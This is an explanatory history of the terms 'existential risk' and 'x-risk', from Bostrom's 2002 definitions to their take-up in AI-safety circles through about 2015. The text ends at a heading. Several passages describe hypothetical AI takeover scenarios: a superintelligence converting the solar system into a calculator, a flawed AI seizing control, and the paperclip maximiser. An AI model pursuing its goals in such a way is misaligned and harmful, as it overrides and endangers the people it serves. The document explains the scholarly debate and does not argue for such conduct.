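# How "existential risk" and "x-risk" became words for the danger of AI

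## What Bostrom meant by "existential risk" in 2002

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or suffer some other disaster that permanently ruins its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in 2002, for a category that included nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts, artificial intelligence and much else. In writing about AI today, "existential risk" and its short form "x-risk" often mean the danger from AI alone. People now argue about the words as well as the danger. Some use them as a plain description, while others associate them with the philosophy of a particular movement.

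The worry is much older than the term. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace it from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose hero outlives the rest of humanity, to an 1863 piece by Samuel Butler, which they consider the first to mention self-improving machines causing human extinction. In the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the early 1980s, researchers proposed that soot from a nuclear war could block out sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". Isaac Asimov had also written a book surveying possible catastrophes. Bostrom added a definition that groups disasters by how much they would destroy and for how long, whatever their cause.

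Bostrom published the paper in March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, while he was at Yale. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He thought very little had been written about existential risks, and complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly.

### Six boxes and an X

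Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group in danger, intensity is how badly each member of it would suffer, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the harm will occur. He sets probability aside and crosses scope with intensity, which gives a grid of six boxes:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
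| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

People can recover from an endurable harm, even an enormous one, or find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the life they aspire to. For a single person, Bostrom's examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The X marks terminal harm to humankind as a whole, and he calls the risks in that box existential.

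Bostrom sets a very high bar for existential risk. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that both would be extremely horrible. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan does not count as an existential risk either, although it might be terminal for the cities hit. He writes that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past, including the two world wars and the Black Death, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

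A risk in Bostrom's sense needs only some subjective probability of disaster, given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that it could not have done so.

Bostrom had practical reasons for giving the X a separate name. He points out that societies cannot learn from existential disasters by trial and error, and that their institutions and attitudes for managing danger developed through smaller disasters that left survivors. Protection against existential disasters is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing, so markets will probably supply too little.

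### Annihilation and lost potential

Under Bostrom's formal definition, a risk is existential if it threatens to annihilate all intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The annihilation clause does not mention human beings. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains the reasoning for such wording. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species or was replaced by another kind of being, that need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that made humans matter. She includes artificial intelligence among the possible successors. On this approach, whether the replacement of humanity by machines would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the machines are like and what they go on to do.

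The clause about lost potential covers disasters that people survive, and Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen sooner. Extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, is therefore only one kind of existential risk. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for cases in which nobody's existence is obviously at stake, but she keeps it for continuity with earlier discussion.

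"Potential" is hard to define. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, humanity has lost none of it, even though the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover this sort of event. Greaves prefers to use expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that humanity's immediate, painless extinction would destroy. A large fraction might be 90%, or 50%. For example, if a free future is worth 100 and both the dictatorship and extinction are worth 0, the takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 1, a loss well above either threshold.

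A third term, "global catastrophic risk", often appears alongside the other two. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book under that title in 2008, and according to Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, they set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Humanity might recover from an event of that size, and the term usually refers to such recoverable dangers, though extinction would pass the death threshold too. Some existential catastrophes might not pass it. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay, includes the possibility that a lasting totalitarian regime could arise with little or no bloodshed.

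In a December 2022 statute, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The statute omits Bostrom's clause about lost potential, so a permanent world dictatorship, which he considered an existential risk, could at most be a global catastrophic risk under the statute.

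### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's own account of potential depends on the idea of posthumanity, by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives. He sorts existential disasters into four classes according to whether humanity reaches posthumanity and what happens if it does. The names of the classes play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

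- A *bang* is sudden extinction, by accident or by design. Someone might engineer a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it has infected.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. If civilisation collapsed after using up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, the survivors might never climb back.
- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself until it could dominate the world, and then arrange everything to suit its own preferences.
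- A *whimper* is slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves away from everything worth having, for instance because beings that spend resources on play lose out to beings that never do.

Bostrom admits to several value judgements in his categories. He says that nobody can tell which outcomes are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Even the bangs, he says, depend on the assumption that it is not worse to be alive than not to exist.

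One of the crunches Bostrom lists is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that people never make it. This would be an existential disaster even if nobody died early and humanity stayed peaceful, prosperous and roughly as it is now for ever. He concludes that there is no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology, since failing to develop technological civilisation is a disaster by definition. Another crunch is a stable world government, perhaps under a religious or ecological movement, that stops technological progress. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, however, and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking.

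Bostrom names moderate global warming as an example of an endurable risk, in the same part of the grid as a worldwide recession. He places runaway warming, a self-reinforcing process that might end in conditions like those on Venus, last among his eleven bangs, and hopes that technology will counteract it in time. Whether warming counts as existential depends on how bad and how permanent its results would be, and Greaves's case of an Earth that can permanently support far fewer people does count. Still, anyone who takes "existential" to mean "most serious" will read the 2002 scheme as a demotion of ordinary climate change.

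### Where artificial intelligence stood

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly in order of probability, though he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. The first is deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone releases tiny self-replicating robots to consume or poison the biosphere. The second is nuclear holocaust. The third is that the world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it switches it off. The fourth is "badly programmed superintelligence", followed by the engineered virus.

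In the entry, a single short paragraph, Bostrom writes that people building the first machine far more intelligent than themselves might give it the wrong goals, for example by making what should be a means into the final aim. In his illustration, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its goal leaves people out and it has enough power to pursue that goal, not because it hates anyone. Bostrom distinguished this from the robot uprising of popular culture, and in a footnote he called the probability of extermination in a conventional war with roughly human-level robots extremely small.

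Bostrom lists "flawed superintelligence" again among the shrieks, with one sentence describing a machine that takes over and carries out faulty goals. The next shriek, a repressive world regime, could also involve AI, because a small group in control of the first superintelligence might choose its goals, leaving a world that reflects only the values of its owners or designers. But nanotechnology gets far more space than AI. In the paper's longest policy example, Bostrom argues that a coalition of states could be justified in striking first against a country that insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without regulation.

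The paper that defined existential risk also argues for developing superintelligence early, on the ground that this would lower the total risk. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against other dangers. He puts superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He reasons that people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it exists it could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology sooner. Developing nanotechnology first, he argues, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allows is if it matters to reach superintelligence by copying human minds, since nanotechnology would make that much easier.

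### The 25% estimate and maxipok

Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% would be misguided, and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers every cause and every class of existential disaster, so it is not an estimate of the danger from AI or of extinction alone, and he attached no date to it. He had discussed particular technologies and some indirect evidence, such as the absence of any visible alien civilisation, but he said there was no room to elaborate on how it all combined, so readers cannot reconstruct the number. His case for paying attention does not depend on the figure, because he thought a probability of about 1% would still merit very serious attention given how much is at stake.

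Bostrom drew a rule from the size of the stakes, which he named maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". Any future without an existential disaster counts as okay, even a century with a conventional world war, so long as humanity recovered. He called maxipok at best a rule of thumb and a prima facie suggestion, and said that there are clearly other moral objectives besides preventing terminal global disaster. He meant it to help set priorities, because he feared that people who want to do good drift towards projects that feel rewarding and away from the work most likely to prevent the worst outcomes. He said only that reducing existential risk should arguably be a "dominant consideration" when people act out of concern for humankind as a whole.

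He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. No action can eliminate the risk of annihilation, so the worst possible outcome of every action is roughly the same. Maximin would then favour whatever is best if the end is near, which Bostrom says implies that everyone should start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it compares actions by how probable they make disaster.

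### Two names that came later

Readers now tend to connect this way of thinking with effective altruism and longtermism, though both names are later than the 2002 paper. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority or, in its strong versions, the most important consideration.

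Still, the resemblance is real. Maxipok ranks causes by how much good they could do, and from 2021 critics argued that the definition of existential risk presupposes longtermism. The paper's passages on future people are guarded, however. Bostrom writes that counting the welfare of future generations increases the harm of an existential disaster by a further factor, whose size depends on whether and how much we discount future benefits.

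Elsewhere Bostrom considers the opposite emphasis. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living would miss it, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. Bostrom does not endorse this premise. He says the "if" is loaded with a profound problem about value, which he leaves unresolved.

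## How AI circles took up the term and shortened it, 2001 to 2012

The term "existential risk" reached people who worried about AI almost a year before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal. On 30 April 2001, the month Bostrom spoke at the Foresight Institute's gathering, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing on a mailing list about whether anyone should try to build superintelligent machines. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that hoped to make such machines safe. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) mentioned "planetary risks", added that Bostrom called them "existential" risks, and asked Bostrom whether the paper was out yet. He used Bostrom's word for the rest of the message.

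The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell formed in 1990 to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, according to the institute's *Support our future*. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom posted a draft to the list on 12 May 2001, with a "spoiler warning" for members who planned to hear him give it again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. In the draft's abstract, he named only two dangers, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In the published abstract, he added nuclear holocaust before them, describing it as a well-known threat.

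The journal that published the paper was transhumanist too. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) describe a first wave of existential risk research in these years, built on an "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview". The places where Bostrom first presented and published the paper support this description.

Bostrom also thanks Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments on the paper, and his short entry on badly programmed superintelligence refers readers to *Friendly AI*, an online work by the institute's Yudkowsky, for further analysis. In February 2002, days before the journal's publication date, members of a mailing list were discussing the top ten ways the world might end, and one of them added "runaway AI". Atkins (2002), in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, recommended Bostrom's paper as one of the more definitive works in the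 area. People in AI circles were thus among the paper's first readers, and they had already developed their own vocabulary. They did not borrow the term from an established academic field.

### What the term added to "Friendly AI"

Before 2001 the Singularity Institute's name for its concern was "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals make it reliably good for people. In a message from early 2001, Yudkowsky set out what he thought humanity's survival depended on. He believed that nanotechnology would destroy civilisation if it came before AI, because it would favour attack over defence and remove the conditions that had so far prevented nuclear war. That left a product of three probabilities:

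P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to create AI makes it Friendly)

If any of the three is zero, humanity does not survive. Yudkowsky gave no numbers. The formula already contains his whole case for working on AI, though it does not use the word "existential".

The phrase "Friendly AI" describes something to build, and it means little to people who aren't interested in AI. Yudkowsky could reach more widely with "existential risk", which describes what everyone stands to lose, whether from AI, a virus or a nuclear war. He could also use it to compare AI with other dangers and consider trade-offs between them. In his April message, he argued that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would help them handle AI. Bostrom gives a similar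 argument for early superintelligence in his paper.

Yudkowsky was replying to Eugene Leitl, who thought even a non-negligible chance of disaster made superintelligent AI a "monumentally bad idea to attempt" and wanted everyone to hold off until they were ready. Leitl sided with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can eliminate existential risk, so the question is how to minimise it. As an example, he compared a certain 20% risk with an option that has a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The second option's overall risk is 0.99 × 60%, or 59.4%, almost three times as high. Yudkowsky thought people who cannot tolerate any existential risk would still choose it, because it is the only option with any chance of complete safety.

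The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky made up the numbers, and in choosing them he assumed what Leitl disputed. He thought that if responsible researchers held back, "rogue factions" would develop AI or nanotechnology in secret, so he gave relinquishment a 60% risk in the example. If slowing down made everyone safer, the same reasoning would favour Leitl. The new term gave the two men a common measure for their disagreement without committing either to a view on whether to build AI.

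### "Astronomical Waste"

In his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom then gave a reason to put existential risk above almost everything else. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, in 2009. In the site's entry on existential risk, LessWrong editors trace its focus on the subject to Bostrom's paper and quote the paper's main passage.

"Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development" argues that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk matters much more than developing technology quickly. If humanity could one day settle other parts of the universe and support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives, every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could realistically speed up or delay settlement only by years or decades, while an existential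 catastrophe would lose the whole future. Bostrom concludes that, on the utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

A simplified calculation gives the same order of magnitude. If the future lasts a billion years and each year has equal value, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the future's value, so it would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk by even that much.

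This mattered to transhumanists because many of them wanted advanced technology soon, and Bostrom was telling the utilitarians among them that safety was worth far more than speed. He limited his conclusion to people who want something like the largest expected number of worthwhile lives, and said that "standard utilitarians" should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". But in their own summary, the LessWrong editors cite an estimate of 10^54 potential future lives and conclude that almost no other task could do as much good, without mentioning utilitarianism at that point.

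The entry's definition changed in a similar direction. In earlier wordings, LessWrong editors defined an existential risk by consequences that "can never be undone", such as extinction or an "eternal evil dictatorship". They later replaced this with "astronomically large negative consequences", which emphasizes size instead of the permanence on which Bostrom's 2002 definition depends.

The argument in "Astronomical Waste" does not single out AI. Reducing the risk from asteroids by one percentage point would be worth just as much as reducing the risk from AI by the same amount. For Bostrom's conclusion to lead readers to work in AI safety or donate to it, they also had to believe that the risk from AI was large and that extra effort would reduce it.

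### The 2006 Singularity Summit

Bostrom spoke about existential risk to an audience interested in AI at the 2006 Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute hosted. "Singularity" here means a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes extremely rapid. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). The talk's title paired existential risks with artificial intelligence, but Bostrom said he would talk mainly about existential risks, which he called his distinctive perspective on the day's issue.

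Bostrom had enlarged the grid since 2002. Intensity now had a third level, "imperceptible", below endurable and terminal. Scope had a new level above global, "transgenerational", for harms that affect later generations as well as everyone alive. The loss of one species of beetle is transgenerational because it is permanent, but imperceptible because hardly anyone would notice it. Ageing is terminal because it may kill everyone now alive, but only global because a later generation could still cure it. An existential risk is both transgenerational and terminal. Bostrom called a cluster of four boxes, including the existential one, "global catastrophic risk".

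The new level solved a problem with the 2002 grid, which classed every global, terminal harm as existential, so that ageing could seem to qualify. The new level also made explicit that the category concerns what Bostrom called "the whole future of humanity", and not only the people who would die. He kept the wording of the 2002 definition.

Badly programmed superintelligence now ranked second among the bangs, behind nanotechnological weapons, up from fourth in 2002. Bostrom said it was easier to see how such a disaster could happen if there were a "very rapid take-off", in which machines quickly went from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but he thought a slower take-off could be dangerous too. Flawed superintelligence again appeared among the shrieks. The higher ranking is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about the odds. He called his criterion for the list "to some extent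 arbitrary" and said the first items were not necessarily the greatest dangers at that moment; nanotechnological weapons, for example, did not exist in 2006.

The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30% over 500 years, and the astronomer Martin Rees had put it at 50% over a century. The judge Richard Posner had called it significant in a book but had not given a number. Bostrom gave his own estimate of 25% and said that all the figures were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He also noted that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

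Bostrom spent part of the talk on why people neglect the subject. He described an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He compared this with how little effort goes into the largest risks, and he recommended the finding to any philanthropists in the audience. He told them that reducing existential risk by even the tiniest amount is "arguably more valuable than anything else you could do", at least on "some sort of utilitarian perspective".

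Yet he did not tell them to give the money to AI research. He said "we don't really know" what to do, and that an idea that seems good may turn out to increase the risk. To reduce existential risk, he first suggested research on methods and on particular risks, and new institutions to bring scholars and policy makers together. He then listed disease surveillance, asteroid tracking, nanotechnology safety and, last, "Friendly AI research", the project of the Singularity Institute, which was hosting the conference. He did not claim that any of these was the best thing to do.

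That autumn the term also appeared as a label for AI alone. A blogger named Peter (2006) gave his three-line post *AI Risks* the tag "existential risks". He repeated Michael Anissimov's remark, made at a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), that the greatest risk of AI is that no small risks will lead up to it. Bostrom had made much the same point about existential risks in general.

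### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky added a detailed argument about AI to the general category of existential risk. On 4 June 2006 he sent two draft chapters to eight mailing lists, including the Extropy Institute's and SL4, a list for discussing the Singularity. The subject line of his email included the phrase "AI and existential risk" (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He called the chapter on AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect any links from his older work, *Creating Friendly AI*. Readers who followed those links would now meet the subject in a book about catastrophes of every kind, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković 2008).

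The chapter came out as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In it Yudkowsky takes Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and asks how people trying to build a Friendly AI could cause one. He distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the builders get the machine they wanted but wanted the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they misunderstand how their own design works. He criticises a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognise expressions of human happiness and to value them. Yudkowsky objects that a powerful machine might satisfy such a goal by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. When Hibbard complained, Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had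 published his.

Yudkowsky's chapter gave people who already accepted the idea of existential risk a reason to think that AI was among the greatest such risks. In an essay on the future of humanity, Bostrom (2009) wrote that the most severe existential risks of the century come from expected technologies. He named engineered viruses, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, and cited Yudkowsky's chapter for the last of these.

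### Where "x-risk" came from

The earliest known use of the short form is about AI. The *x-risk* entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, gives as its first example the headline "Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed", which IEET put on the transcript of the Summit talk on 8 September 2007. Bostrom does not use the short form in the talk. IEET had close ties to his work, and Oxford University's record of his 2002 paper lists IEET as the journal's publisher.

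The headline's writer did not explain "X-Risk", so they probably expected IEET's readers to understand it, and people may well have been using it for some time. A limited search of the extropian and SL4 archives found no earlier example, but those archives are large. The word existed by 2007 but may be older.

The "x" in "x-risk" has two plausible origins. It may come from Bostrom's 2002 grid, which marks existential risk with an X. He also calls the category "the one marked with an X" in his text, so anyone who had read the paper had seen existential risk represented by that letter. Or people may have shortened "existential" by its sound, as English speakers do when they write X for "ex", which they could have done without ever seeing the grid.

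The letter X had another use in the same circles. *Classifying Extinction Risks*, a post by the Lifeboat Foundation, discusses a scale of disasters by the futurist Jamais Cascio, whose last class is X, "Planetary Elimination". His example is post-Singularity beings dismantling the planet to make computing material. No known document connects Cascio's scale with "x-risk", so it shows only that X already suggested the worst possible case. No early user is known to have explained the abbreviation, so it is unclear whether it came from the grid or the sound, and both could have helped it spread.

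"X-risk" did not yet mean the danger from AI in particular, despite the subject of that first headline. In *Stross on xrisks*, posted on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* in 2011 or later, Arenamontanus used "xrisks" for the whole range of threats. The short form tended to lose part of Bostrom's definition. Word Spy defines it as a danger that could lead to human extinction, which leaves out disasters that people survive.

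### LessWrong, 2010 to 2013

By 2010 users of LessWrong were arguing about how much of existential risk AI accounted for. In August of that year *Other Existential Risks* reminded readers that "unsafe AI is not the only existential risk" and pointed them to lectures from a 2008 conference on various global catastrophic risks. The reminder suggests that readers were treating existential risk and unsafe AI as much the same.

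A commenter on *Other Existential Risks* explained why someone might accept the broad category and still concentrate on AI. Most existential risks attract attention because of their smaller versions. Governments pay for research against engineered diseases because an outbreak could kill many people without killing everyone, and campaigners against nuclear weapons think more about the expected casualties of a war than about the chance of an unusually severe nuclear winter. These efforts also give some protection against the worst case. On this reasoning, a danger without smaller versions gets less help, and Anissimov had said that AI was such a danger. The argument depends on his being right, because if AI causes visible accidents first, it too will attract attention.

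Later in 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a critique titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted the description of AGI as "a potential existential risk" but rejected the "Scary Idea", the much stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proven way to make it friendly would very probably destroy humanity. He complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for that claim anywhere. Goertzel used "existential risk" in Bostrom's sense, for something that might happen, so he could apply the term to AI while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

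LessWrong users added "AI" to "x-risk" when they meant AI in particular. In a thread headed *against "AI risk"*, one commenter compared "AI x-risk" with "bio x-risk" and "nanotech x-risk". He also distinguished x-risk from catastrophic risk, because a philanthropist might think AI more likely to cause extinction but still prefer to work on biology, where lesser catastrophes seemed more likely in the medium term.

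The Singularity Institute soon used the compound "AI x-risk" in its appeals for help. On 13 November 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, posted *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* on LessWrong. In a passage that Word Spy quotes, he gives several reasons readers might want to do this. They might think reducing the risk of human extinction is the most valuable thing they can do, they might already be comfortable and want to do something "epic and cool", or they might like the people already doing it. Only the first reason resembles Bostrom's utilitarian argument.

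Muehlhauser also wrote that much of the existing "strategy work for AI x-risk reduction" was vague, cited little related work and used its authors' private vocabulary. It was spread over so many blog posts, forum messages and mailing lists, including the lists that had brought the term to AI circles in 2001, that busy researchers could not find it. He asked volunteers to collect and clarify it.

Seven months later another LessWrong user tried to list the people in the field. *X-Risk Roll Call* dates from about June 2013, since its author updated it on the 28th of that month and already used the Singularity Institute's new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of its 68 names, 36 are under a joint heading for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The list includes Hibbard and Goertzel, so it did not exclude people for disagreeing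 with Yudkowsky. It also includes people from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Skoll Global Threats Fund, with backgrounds in meteorology, public health and international policy.

The author says that he is not listing "every machine intelligence researcher", only those who seem aware of the "possible existential impact of their work", as if AI were the obvious place to look for x-risk researchers. In practice he chose people who belonged to groups such as MIRI or had written specifically on x-risk. The list omitted Rees, Leslie and Posner, whose books Bostrom had cited at the 2006 Summit. When a commenter suggested them, the author said he was unsure whether to count people who "were not x-risk researchers" but had written "a piece or two about x-risk".

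## How institutes, books and effective altruist funding fixed the term to AI, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 the founders of a new research centre at Cambridge named it the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). One of them, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, also helped start the Future of Life Institute in the United States in 2014. That September, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, quoted Tallinn as saying he had been looking for opportunities "to push this X-risk ecosystem forward". Word Spy uses the passage to illustrate the short form of the term. Tallinn was giving about $500,000 a year to research.

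The "ecosystem" consisted of a few small organisations. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, also reported that Elon Musk had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers working on the risks of advanced AI. This gift for work on a single hazard was about five times the two budgets combined.

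The names of CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute do not mention AI, and some researchers in the field were turning to other dangers. Beard and Torres describe a "third wave" of research that drew on environmental science, disaster studies and public policy. They cite an early example from 2014, a paper in which Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined ideas about existential risk with "planetary boundaries", proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth's natural systems.

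Outsiders tended to notice the work on AI. In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, Love (2016) asked whether superintelligent machines would put humanity "at existential risk", and wrote that universities such as MIT, Oxford and Cambridge had established institutes to address the issue. This description leaves out the institutes' other research.

### Bostrom's revised definition

As the field grew, Bostrom revised his 2002 definition of existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), which the journal *Global Policy* printed in 2013, defined it as a threat of either "premature extinction" for intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of most of its "potential for desirable future development". Later writers quote this version at least as often as the 2002 one.

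The word "premature" is new. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Greaves points out that if humanity lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for a decision. Bostrom calls extinction premature if it happens before "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. He would count it as an existential success if humanity realised a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out when the universe could no longer support life.

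Technological maturity also replaced posthumanity in Bostrom's four classes of disaster, and he dropped the names that played on T. S. Eliot. The old and new classes correspond roughly as follows:

| 2002 | 2013 | What happens in the 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
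| Shriek | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value, for good |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently |

The extinction category no longer requires a sudden end, as the "bang" category did. Some of the old "whimpers" now count as flawed realizations, because Bostrom includes a good start that is bound to decay in that category.

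The word "desirable" is also new, and it makes a value judgement part of the definition. Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative. In one of his examples, machines replace people and build a rich and capable civilisation, but none of the machines is conscious, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy it. Calling that future a catastrophe takes a value judgement, as it did with the old shrieks. Recognising extinction or stagnation does not, because Bostrom defines them by what happens and not by how bad it is. He compares the concept with democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but some harder cases require value judgements.

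Bostrom also narrowed the definition of existential risk. In his 2006 talk he had required terminal harm that was "transgenerational", reaching beyond the people now alive. He now distinguished harm to numerous generations from "pan-generational" harm, which affects all or almost all future generations, and said only pan-generational harm could be existential. A disaster that ruined life for a thousand years and then ended would not qualify.

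Bostrom still argued from the astronomical number of possible future lives, but he now added reasons for people who reject this arithmetic. The philosopher Robert Adams had described humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end or drastically shrink that project. Such a catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences, and people may have a duty to look after what their ancestors passed on. Bostrom therefore thought many moral views would support reducing existential risk, though they might disagree about how much priority it deserves.

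Bostrom also drew on the language of environmentalism, comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air to give an unusual account of sustainability. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or drift through space for a long time, but in mid-air it burns fuel that will soon run out. If the pilot saves fuel by hovering, the rocket eventually crashes. Bostrom thought humanity should look for a safe path to technological maturity instead of trying to stay where it was, though the shortest path might not be the best one.

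The paper covers hazards of every kind, but Bostrom's account of which ones people neglect gives reason to focus on AI. He worried that new money would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. His examples of far more important areas began with machine superintelligence, followed by advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, risks related to the idea that the world is a simulation, and future advances in synthetic biology. He also feared that researchers would turn to global catastrophic risks that were barely existential. A funder who followed this advice would have had good reason to support research on superintelligence rather than climate change, which already had a large scientific community.

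Bostrom complained that most discussion of existential risk had been only about extinction, and he meant his four classes of existential risk to correct this. They had little effect on ordinary usage, and people went on treating "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as synonyms.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, was about AI alone. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Chen opened her article with Bostrom and his best-known thought experiment, in which someone gives a machine the goal of getting as many paper clips as possible. The machine collects them, then works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and improves itself. As its power grows, it buys paper clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory for making them. Nobody in the story intends any harm,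 and the machine is following its instructions.

The book reached far more people than the mailing lists and journals where Bostrom had set out the general idea. In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) called it a best-seller and said Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had applauded it. Wilks himself did not admire the book, and he thought science fiction had helped revive the old fear of intelligent machines.

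Many readers now knew the inventor of the term "existential risk" as the man who warned about AI, and this probably did much to link the term to AI in their minds. Some academic readers made the connection explicitly. Brundage's (2015) review of the book in the journal *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, listed "existential risk" first among its keywords, ahead of "artificial intelligence".

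### Effective altruists choose a cause

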